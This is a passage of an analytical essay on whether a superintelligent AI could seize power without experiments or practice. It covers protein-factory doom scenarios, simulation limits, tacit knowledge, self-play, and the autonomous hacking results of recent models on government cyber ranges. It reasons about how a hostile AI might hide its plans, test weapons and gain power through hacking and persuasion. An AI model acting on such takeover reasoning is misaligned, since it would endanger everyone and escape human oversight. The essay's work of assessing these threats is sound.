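Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models lack the kind of reasoning the test requires. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he accepts that they can find patterns in many examples and could probably derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had too little data to find those assumptions by looking for patterns, and nobody can derive a theory's starting assumptions from the theory itself. Einstein had to guess them, and Zahavy calls present models "structurally incapable" of such a leap.

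An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives this some support. According to 张's article, they trained a model on plenty of data about the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. But "structurally incapable" goes too far. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it also relied heavily on ideas already in the literature.

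AI is also helping people propose new physics. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a theory of quantum gravity developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory reproduces a known formula for black holes and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. Other physicists' reactions were mixed. But physicists already had several theories of quantum gravity, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that they lack experiments to show which, if any, is right. More intelligence would produce better candidate theories, but wouldn't by itself supply the missing measurements.

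### New inventions and old ones

Unlike a theory of gravity, which can be tested later, a device has to work. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky repeated the mail-order scenario as a minimum example of what a superintelligence could do. In this version, the tiny protein factory builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Nikita Sokolsky replied in *Contra EY* (2022) that this tacitly assumes the AI can invent all this without the trial and error that human inventors need.

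Sokolsky grants that people sometimes build things very fast. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but its engineers had four decades of experience with aeroplanes. Nobody has built anything like Yudkowsky's machines, so Sokolsky compares them with inventions that were fundamentally new.

| Invention | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 |
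| Submarine | First working model to one that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthetic mRNA to mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental devices to commercial lighting | At least 30 |

Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. Until then, it would depend on people to run its experiments and supply its materials. Even a pencil requires wood, graphite, metal and rubber from several countries. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have to keep people alive and cooperative for decades. Sokolsky expects that a hostile AI could still succeed in the end, but that people would have far more time to notice and respond.

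The figures in the table are a weak basis for the 30-year estimate. They include long periods when few people were working on the problem, and several end with mass production, which an inventor with a single deadly device wouldn't need. The clearest case is the atomic bomb, which the United States used to destroy Hiroshima less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938.

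The bomb also shows how experience and calculation can be combined. The US tested its plutonium bomb in New Mexico because the design was difficult and nobody could be sure it would work. It dropped the simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one before. The designers could trust their calculations only because they had spent years measuring how uranium behaves. Engineers can sometimes skip the final test of a new machine, usually because they have already tested its parts and materials.

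### The cost of exact simulation

A superintelligence could perhaps do its trial and error in computer simulations. *Contra EY* includes a commenter's objection that, to replace experiments entirely, the AI would have to simulate physical systems perfectly, which may be impossible, and efficiently, which is probably even harder.

The cost rises fast because of quantum physics. A particle that can be in two states takes two numbers to describe, but n such particles together can require

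2ⁿ numbers.

For 50 particles, that is about a million billion. For 300, it is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid this exponential growth for many systems, but nobody has one large and reliable enough to simulate a living cell.

Chemists usually simplify the problem by treating atoms as balls joined by springs. Even then, the simulation must use steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so quickly. A protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold requires 500 billion steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. If a computer took a ten-thousandth of a second for each step, the simulation would take a year and a half, and its accuracy would still be limited by the simplified model.

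The commenter also appeals to the theory of computation. Many problems, including finding the best fold for a protein in standard simplified models, are what computer scientists call NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem exactly without the time required growing extremely fast as the problem gets bigger, and most computer scientists think none exists.

This is a good argument against perfect simulation, but an inventor rarely needs one. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an engineer can choose to work with easy ones. Another commenter on Sokolsky's essay suggested that an AI would avoid proteins whose shape is hard to predict and build its device from many simple parts, as human engineers do when they use standard bolts and beams. When an exact calculation would take too much computation, the inventor needs an approximation that is accurate enough for the design, and such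 approximations usually come from measurements.

### Trading thought for tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilization of brilliant minds would sometimes have to wait for an experiment. But on their book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that thinking can reduce the number of experiments and the time they take. They suggest that an AI could:

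- find the answer in earlier observations, or in a simulation
- look for a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results
- test many things in one complicated experiment, then untangle the data
- build equipment that does experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes many drugs and responds to radio signals
- design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, and skip the test

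Some of these methods can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain microbe. Testing each chemical separately takes 1,000 tests, but ten tests of mixtures are enough. Each chemical is given a different ten-digit binary number. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the microbe, the matching digit of the right chemical's number is 1, and if it doesn't, that digit is 0. All ten tests can run at the same time.

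Combining unreliable tests can also give a reliable result. If a test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority of 21 independent tests will be right about 97 percent of the time. But this works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If a drug is safe in mice and poisonous in people, testing it on more mice won't reveal the danger. Similarly, the ten mixtures give a misleading result if two of the chemicals react with each other. These methods work best for someone who already understands the system fairly well.

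Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers can change a program in minutes, so they try things and fix what breaks. Nobody can repair a probe near Saturn, so its engineers think much harder beforehand and give it general-purpose instruments for experiments they haven't thought of yet. This shows that people adapt when tests become harder to run. But the engineers know the laws of motion extremely well, and they test the parts on Earth for years. Even so, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

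Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is Einstein. They say that general relativity wasn't tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. They think the delay held up nothing important, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could see that it was right. Scientists prefer new predictions because people are tempted to adjust a theory to fit facts they already know. A reasoner without that weakness could give old evidence its full weight. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilization could have found quicker tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites. Engineers programmed the GPS satellites with one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so the system would work either way.

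The history is less favourable to pure reasoning than this suggests. The eight years make sense only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got half the correct value. He corrected it in November 1915, a week before he presented the theory's final equations. Mercury's orbit had also misled Urbain Le Verrier decades earlier. In 1846, he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan, which does not exist. His reasoning was similar in both cases, and astronomers needed telescopes to learn that it had failed for Mercury.

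A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes, and might have judged bent space a likelier explanation than Vulcan much earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that slow human habits are a bad guide to how many experiments are necessary. Their examples support needing far fewer, but nearly all come from fields where people had already made the basic measurements.

### AlphaFold and its training data

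Both sides cite AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that in 2020 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Yudkowsky recalls in "AGI Ruin" that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that they have asked this less often since AlphaFold.

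AlphaFold succeeded by avoiding exact simulation. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured over decades and collected in a public archive founded in 1971. It also compares a protein's chain with related chains from other species. If two links tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold therefore relies on both laboratory work and the results of evolution's long process of trial and error.

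AlphaFold still saves a great deal of experimental work. Its database contains over 200 million predicted structures, according to Exame, more than a thousand for every measured structure used in training. For most of them, a biologist can start from the prediction instead of a long experiment. AlphaFold is strong evidence both that some new questions about nature can be answered without new measurements and that the ability to answer them has to come from data.

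Sokolsky argued in 2022 that a huge gap remained between predicting simple structures and designing a working factory out of proteins. AlphaFold 2 gave only one shape for each protein, although proteins move, and it left out the metals and small molecules that many of them need. DeepMind closed part of this gap in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, metals and many other molecules. Sokolsky's expectation of decades of laboratory work looks too pessimistic for this part of the problem. But a machine made of proteins would also have to move, get energy and build other things in the right order. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures, and an AI designing protein factories would have no comparable set of examples.

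### Problems whose answers were already available

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for 167 years, but solving it required no measurements because the rules of mathematics fully determined the answer.

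A month earlier, Claude had solved a historical puzzle about encryption. Much of the world's encryption uses standard "elliptic curves", which the US National Security Agency generated from numbers called seeds. The agency never explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Human investigators had followed an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

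This was a question about the physical world, but the published seeds contained enough information to settle it. Each seed is 160 bits long. If the clock counted seconds, there would be only about 315 million possible starting values in ten years, and the chance that any of the wrong ones would produce even one of the seeds is less than one in 10³⁹. Anyone who guessed the right generator could therefore try every starting value on a computer and be practically certain that a match was correct.

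In both problems, the available information was enough to single out the right answer, and a computer could quickly check a proposed answer. The falling apple lacks both features. They don't always go together. A physicist in 1911 had good clues to general relativity but no quick way to confirm it. Someone designing a new protein can test it fairly quickly in a laboratory, but may not have enough information to get it right the first time. Even in mathematics, an AI makes many mistakes before it finds a proof, but each one takes only some computing time. Claude also used trial and error, but it could run all its trials on a computer.

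So a skeptic can't infer from the history of physics that hard problems always need new data, and a defender can't infer from the Riemann hypothesis that a superintelligence could solve any problem just by thinking. Breaking into a computer system resembles mathematics, at least when the attacker has a copy of the software and can test an attack privately. But predicting how a new microbe will spread through a population depends partly on facts that nobody has measured.

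### Waiting for the laboratory

In medicine, even good reasoning leaves a long wait for test results. Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs, and its models predict the shapes of proteins and how strongly a molecule will interact with its target. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Yet Exame reported in October, about six years after AlphaFold 2, that the next step was to take its drug candidates into clinical trials, which are needed to show that they are safe and work in patients.

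Before such trials, nobody could have been sure how well the Covid vaccines would work. *Contra EY* notes that Moderna made its first batch 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. The design hardly changed before US regulators authorized the vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after the sequence was published. In hindsight, the trials only added confidence that Moderna's first idea was right. But when the German company CureVac tested a vaccine based on the same principle, it prevented only 48 percent of cases, compared with about 94 percent for Moderna's. Some of the difference arose because CureVac's vaccine faced newer variants of the virus.

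Laboratories can automate part of this work. 张 describes research groups whose AI systems choose an experiment, have robots carry it out and use the result to form a new hypothesis. Such a system wastes little time between experiments, but it still has to wait for cells to grow before it can read a result.

A hostile AI would not need a regulator's permission, and it might be willing to act on a design that had only a moderate chance of working. It could also release several different designs at once. Clinical trials are therefore a poor guide to how long a weapon would take to develop. But a single failure can expose a secret plan, so an AI with something to hide would still have reason to test its designs first. The easiest way around this problem would be to use things that already work, such as existing software, money and weapons. The AI would then need less new science, but it would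 have to be good at hacking, persuasion or fighting.

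## Can a skill be learned without practising it?

Existing software and weapons are useless to anyone who can't operate them, and people usually need years of practice to become good at hacking, negotiating or commanding soldiers. Long before modern AI, philosophers and sociologists argued that some of what skilled people know can't be learned by reading.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous the distinction between knowing a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy, and knowing how to do something, such as swim. He rejected the idea that a skill consists of facts about the task, arguing that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one.

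His best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that a chess player had to consult a rule, such as "protect the king", before every good move. The player can choose and apply that rule well or badly. If doing that well required consulting another rule, and so on, the player would never move. At some point, the player must be able to choose and apply a rule well without consulting another one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes several replies. People leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the doorknob opens the door without saying it to themselves. If knowledge of facts can guide action automatically, the regress never starts. In a harder case, a learner watches a swimmer and correctly believes the instructor's remark "that is a way in which you could swim too", but would still drown. Some philosophers answer that a swimmer knows the same fact in a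 practical form. Carlotta Pavese compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out.

Ryle's distinction concerns what know-how is, so it can't settle whether a machine has to practise to acquire know-how. A computer given a program for long division can divide immediately. A copy of a trained neural network has the original's skills without any practice of its own, although the original had to learn them.

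The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose example of such unspoken know-how was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards that side, along a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of tilt. At 5 metres a second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner, who can't do the calculation while falling. But a computer can do it hundreds of times a second, and engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves. Some knowledge is tacit only because people are too slow to use it in any other form.

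### Lasers that would not work

Scientists rely on tacit knowledge too. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new type of gas laser, which a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. He found nobody who had made one work using only written sources, even internal reports. The successful laboratories had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

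Collins explained one cause in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the electric charge, on the bench. The wire from there to the top of the laser was then so long that its inductance, which slows changes in current, was too high. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

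This detail was missing from the instructions, but a clever reader might have worked it out. The laser needed an electrical pulse so short that no spark could form. The pulse's length is roughly proportional to the square root of the inductance, so quadrupling the inductance doubles it. An AI that knew this could have told the builders to shorten the wire to reduce the inductance.

Not everything was so easy to infer, since even the inventors didn't fully understand their laser. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. One laboratory tried and failed to machine electrodes to a precise mathematical shape, while an American group used pieces of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Collins also reports that the early articles deliberately left out details, so they were a poor test of what writing can convey. The Canadians had built the first laser by trial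 and error, with nobody to teach them.

A lack of tacit knowledge can delay even experts for years. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. No one in the West could repeat the result until 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

Unlike a journal article, a language model can answer questions, so it might fill in some missing details. A randomised trial in 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. About 5 percent of those who could use language models completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Today's models are stronger, but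 the result suggests that good written advice was still a poor substitute for laboratory practice.

### Reed's argument

Tom Reed applies the case for practice to AI companies' plans to automate their own research. Many people expect that AI systems able to do this research would soon produce a superintelligence inside a data centre. Reed thinks they would produce something that does well on tests and fails outside, for four reasons:

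1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI systems have outscored law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no record of anyone doing the work. Training on written advice is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.
3. Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from the same amount of data, doesn't help if there are no relevant data at all.
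4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because an isolated AI can't tell whether it is really improving and doesn't know what people outside want.

Reed expects superintelligence, if it comes, to result from slow and expensive work in the economy rather than from a sudden advance in an isolated laboratory.

Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks AI lacks comparable data for most other tasks. For example, there is no equivalent of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for winning a knife fight.

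### Fifteen thousand years of chess

In self-play, the AI produces its own practice data. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with the rules of chess and random moves. It played against itself and adjusted its neural network to predict which moves its search would choose and who would win. After four hours it was stronger than the then-current version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing eight games a day would need about 15,000 years to play that many.

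AlphaZero supports Reed's claim that skill needs practice, since it practised far more than any human player. But it also shows that practice needn't take long, because it played many games at the same time on thousands of specialized chips, and each game took much less time than a human one.

Most real tasks don't offer such unlimited practice. *Limits to Learning*, a skeptical essay, gives the example of the Moon landing. The astronauts trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and the engineers had enough money to build rockets that failed.

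Self-play can also teach the wrong habits for a skill that involves other people. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe but have to cooperate along the way. In 2021, researchers at Facebook used self-play alone to train a program on a version without conversation. It became superhuman when only two countries played, but in the full game its style was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games. The copies had developed conventions that other players didn't share.

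The researchers solved this by combining self-play with records of human games. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of the resulting programs had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. So Reed is right that self-play can't reveal how people behave, but the programs could learn that from existing records instead of practising against people.

### From a simulator to the real world

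A physical task has no complete rulebook, so engineers have to approximate reality in a simulator. The AI may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Engineers often deal with this by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and delays between attempts. A system that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with the real world, as long as real conditions fall within the simulated range.

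OpenAI used this method in 2019 to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. Conventional software calculated which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The network practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The real hand could then keep working when researchers tied two of its fingers together or poked it with a toy giraffe, but it solved only 60 percent of ordinary scrambles and 20 percent of the hardest ones.

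Drones have since done better. In 2023, a system called Swift from the University of Zurich raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It had practised for about a month of simulated flying time, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. Its engineers had also recorded a short stretch of real flight and used it to correct the simulator. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in a competition in Abu Dhabi.

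These results count against a strict reading of Reed's fourth claim. Swift got nearly all its practice in a simulator, and a little real data was enough to make that practice useful. But the physics of flight is well understood, and anyone can see who has won a race. Swift also learned only one track, and unlike the human pilots, it couldn't continue after a crash. A war would be much harder to simulate accurately, because the simulation would also have to include enemies' decisions.

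### Learning from recordings

An AI may also be able to learn by studying other people's practice. Kaj Sotala argues for this from research on human experts, whose skill has two parts. Experts use pattern recognition to see at once what kind of situation they are in and what to do, and mental simulation to work out what would happen if they tried something.

Sotala gives the example of a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The main fire had been in a basement that nobody knew about. The officer knew from experience what a kitchen fire should be like, and this one was different.

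People develop such patterns by trying things and getting feedback. But Sotala points out that feedback can also come from records. Chess players cover the next move in a grandmaster's game, guess it and then check. They spend more time on this kind of study than on playing serious matches. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, emails and online discussions, and study huge numbers of them at once. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next word.

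An AI might have an even bigger advantage in mental simulation. According to research Sotala cites, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps in their heads, probably because of limited working memory. Even within those limits, one professor predicted Poland's change to a market economy fairly well from inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The prediction went wrong mainly because the government closed unproductive factories more cautiously than it had promised. A computer could track many more variables and revise its model after such a mistake.

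Sotala concludes that a lack of interaction with the world wouldn't necessarily slow an AI's learning much. He thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without it, though physics would probably require new experiments. He accepts that an AI needs outside data to check a simulation of human behaviour, but thinks recordings could often provide that data.

A weakness of this argument is that a record shows what happened after the action somebody took, but not what would have happened after a different one. A student of negotiation who reads that an offer of $100 succeeded can't tell whether $80 would have succeeded too. To find out, the student needs many similar cases in which people made different offers, or a good model of how people respond.

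Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025, learned such a model for the video game Minecraft. Its task was to find a diamond, which requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers gave it about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and never let it play the game during training. One part of the system, a neural network, first learned to predict the next images from the previous ones and the player's actions. Another part learned to imitate the players. Dreamer 4 then practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, where it could try things the players hadn't done.

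When the agent played the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of attempts, an iron one in 29 percent, and found a diamond in only 0.7 percent. It could learn the whole task without playing the game, but the skill was unreliable, and errors could accumulate over 20,000 actions.

Dreamer 4 needed a record of people doing the task, which Reed says is missing for most tasks. But it learned most of what it needed about the effects of keystrokes from only 100 hours of video that included them. The rest of the record could be video alone. The internet has a great deal of video of people cooking, repairing engines and giving speeches, so there are more useful records than Reed's argument suggests, though far fewer of secret negotiations or military planning.

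### How much better learning could help

Reed is right that no learner can extract information from data that don't exist. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 shows how a shortage of data holds back even a very large model. It estimates a language model's average prediction error from N, the number of adjustable numbers in its network, and D, the number of word fragments in its training text:

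error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

Making the network infinitely large removes the second term but leaves the third. An infinitely large network trained on a billion fragments of text would have an error of 2.93. A network with only a billion adjustable numbers, trained on 20 billion fragments, would have a lower error of 2.58.

But the formula describes one way of training networks, and a better method would have a different formula. Children learn to speak from perhaps a hundred million words, far fewer than a language model uses, so it must be possible to learn from much less data. A method that did this would help with any task that has some relevant data, and nearly all tasks do, because different tasks have a lot in common.

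### When practice at one task helps with another

Sotala mentions that children learning a musical instrument learned faster if they already played another one, apparently in part because they could read music without thinking about it. This is an example of transfer, which means using ability gained in one task to do another. With enough transfer, an AI could become good at tasks it had never practised.

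Reed sees little evidence of transfer from reinforcement learning. If transfer were common, he says, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now, and they wouldn't need to build so many separate training tasks. Published results are mixed. In a 2025 study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues gave language models reinforcement learning on 92,000 problems in six subjects. Practice in other subjects improved the models at mathematics, programming and science, but they needed direct practice to get much better at logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting what a program would do. The researchers suggested that transfer worked for subjects that had already appeared often in the models' training text.

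Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models the same year and found that most models that had become good at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also made it better at other tasks, while imitating written solutions often made it worse at them. So the training method may partly explain why skills don't transfer. Both studies used models much weaker than today's best, and mostly tested written problems with definite answers. Practice at programming may carry over especially well to hacking, because both depend on understanding code.

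A system could also improve how it learns, then pick up new skills quickly when it needed them. Reed doubts that an isolated AI could develop such a method, because it would need a varied set of real problems to test it on. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers had a program search for a better reinforcement learning rule, based on the progress of many agents in a wide range of simulated tasks. The rule it found also worked well in games that weren't used in the search. A learning method can therefore improve in simulation and remain useful on unfamiliar tasks, although the ones tested here were still games with clear scores.

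### Misleading scores and unknown preferences

Without a clear score, an AI may practise the wrong thing. Reed cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If a school rewards teachers for exam results, they may teach tricks for passing exams, and the results will then be a worse measure of what pupils know.

A high test score can overstate an AI's skill even if nobody cheats. Suppose a laboratory tests many versions of an AI, and each score is the sum of real skill and luck. If skill and luck follow bell curves of equal width, a version that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points more skilled than average. Reinforcement learning can make this gap much wider, because it rewards the system for exploiting any flaw in the test.

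Reed's example is SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software. The people who maintain the programs would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. That is a serious error rate, but more than half would still be good enough. Goodhart's law is a reason to discount test results, most of all where nobody can define success precisely, and not at all in chess, where winning is both the score and the goal.

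Reed's other argument against simulation comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and shows up only in what they buy and sell. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. On this view, nobody can simulate customers' reactions to a new product, because the customers haven't formed their preferences yet.

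This argument is stronger against planning an economy than against learning a skill. A good negotiator doesn't know what a stranger wants before they meet, but knows how to find out. Human preferences are also partly predictable. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model play each person. The imitations predicted people's answers to a social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The imitations were less accurate at predicting decisions in economic games. A survey answer is also much easier to predict than the success of a new product.

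Reed also describes playing Twilight Imperium, a board game about galactic conquest that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy that becomes useless within minutes. He expects a superintelligence that leaves its data centre to feel much the same. But someone wins each of those games, despite facing equally unpredictable opponents. Reed's experience shows that preparation alone isn't enough for him to win, which leaves open how well a much better and faster learner would do.

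### What can replace practice in the world

An AI can do without most real-world practice if it has an accurate simulator and a clear way to score its attempts. The simulator can be built from known rules, as in chess, from physics, as in drone racing, or from recordings, as in Minecraft. If the simulator is slightly wrong, a little real experience may be enough to correct it. Having a closely related skill can also reduce the practice needed, particularly if the AI already knows a lot about the new task.

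Each part of a plan to seize power therefore needs its own assessment. Hackers can often rehearse in private. Someone who wants to win over a government official can study many recorded conversations, but has no reliable simulator of that official and may not learn for months whether the attempt succeeded.

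## How did AI systems become good at hacking?

Hacking means making a computer do something its owner hasn't allowed, and many takeover stories rely on it. In early 2024, AI models failed almost nine out of ten hacking tasks meant for apprentices, which skeptics could cite in reply. The models have since improved too much for that reply to work, and how they improved is some of the best evidence we have on the practice objection.

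### From apprentice tasks to a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses two kinds of hacking test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The table combines results from three AISI publications (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*) with those of a test that AISI announced on 1 December 2026.

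| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10 percent |
| Late 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | 50 percent |
| April 2026 | Expert-level tasks | 73 percent |
| April 2026 | "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on an undefended network | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | "The Last Ones", with a newer version of the same model | 6 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | "Zero Energy", an attack on a hardened network | All 12 attempts |

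The results from April and May 2026 come from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to selected companies and software developers. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours to complete.

AISI also measures tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, but AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

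AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier simulated networks, and did not plant a way in, as it had before. It spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the first try, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received a goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses about the unfamiliar network, designed experiments to test them and built tools they lacked. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks. The models evidently already had most of the skill they needed and learned the rest during the attack, usually in less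 than a day.

### Untrained does not mean unpractised

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They call the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". AISI's figures fit this account, since its doubling time for hacking is close to the 4.2 months it calculates for software engineering in general from data by METR, a non-profit that tests AI.

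The skill appeared suddenly, though. Finding a flaw in a program is different from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but exploited the ones it had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

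Steady progress can produce a jump like this because the chances of success at each step of a long plan multiply. If a model's reliability per step rises from 60 to 90 percent, its success rate on a ten-step attack rises from 0.6 to 35 percent. A model that almost never succeeds may be much closer to succeeding than its score suggests, and a skeptic who relies on present failures can be wrong within months.

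But a model that nobody deliberately trained to hack may still have practised hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot looked for such practice while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that material about hacking had got into its training text, and that some of its reinforcement-learning tasks involved looking for security flaws. Other companies' training data probably contain similar material, since people publish a lot about computer security and programmers often have to fix security flaws.

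Moonshot then removed this hacking material and kept the general programming tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81 percent on a test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version trained with the material scored 90.5 percent. The released model therefore reached about nine tenths of the unfiltered version's score, and it outperformed its predecessor.

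This is good evidence of transfer, because the filtered model should have done far worse if skill at hacking came mainly from practising hacking. The comparison with the predecessor is less informative than the one between the two new versions, because the predecessor presumably differs in many other ways. Direct practice still helped, since the filtered model failed on 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5 percent. The gap might be wider on a harder test.

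The experiment also can't show that a model could hack without any relevant practice, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still practised programming on a huge scale. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash and a hacker looking for a way in both have to work out what a program will do with input its author didn't expect. The filter may also have missed some material, as happened with the models trained on old books. Moonshot would have to remove the programming as well to find out how much of the skill came from it, and that would ruin the model for most customers. The result supports transfer between closely related skills, but it is little evidence about whether practice at programming would help with negotiation.

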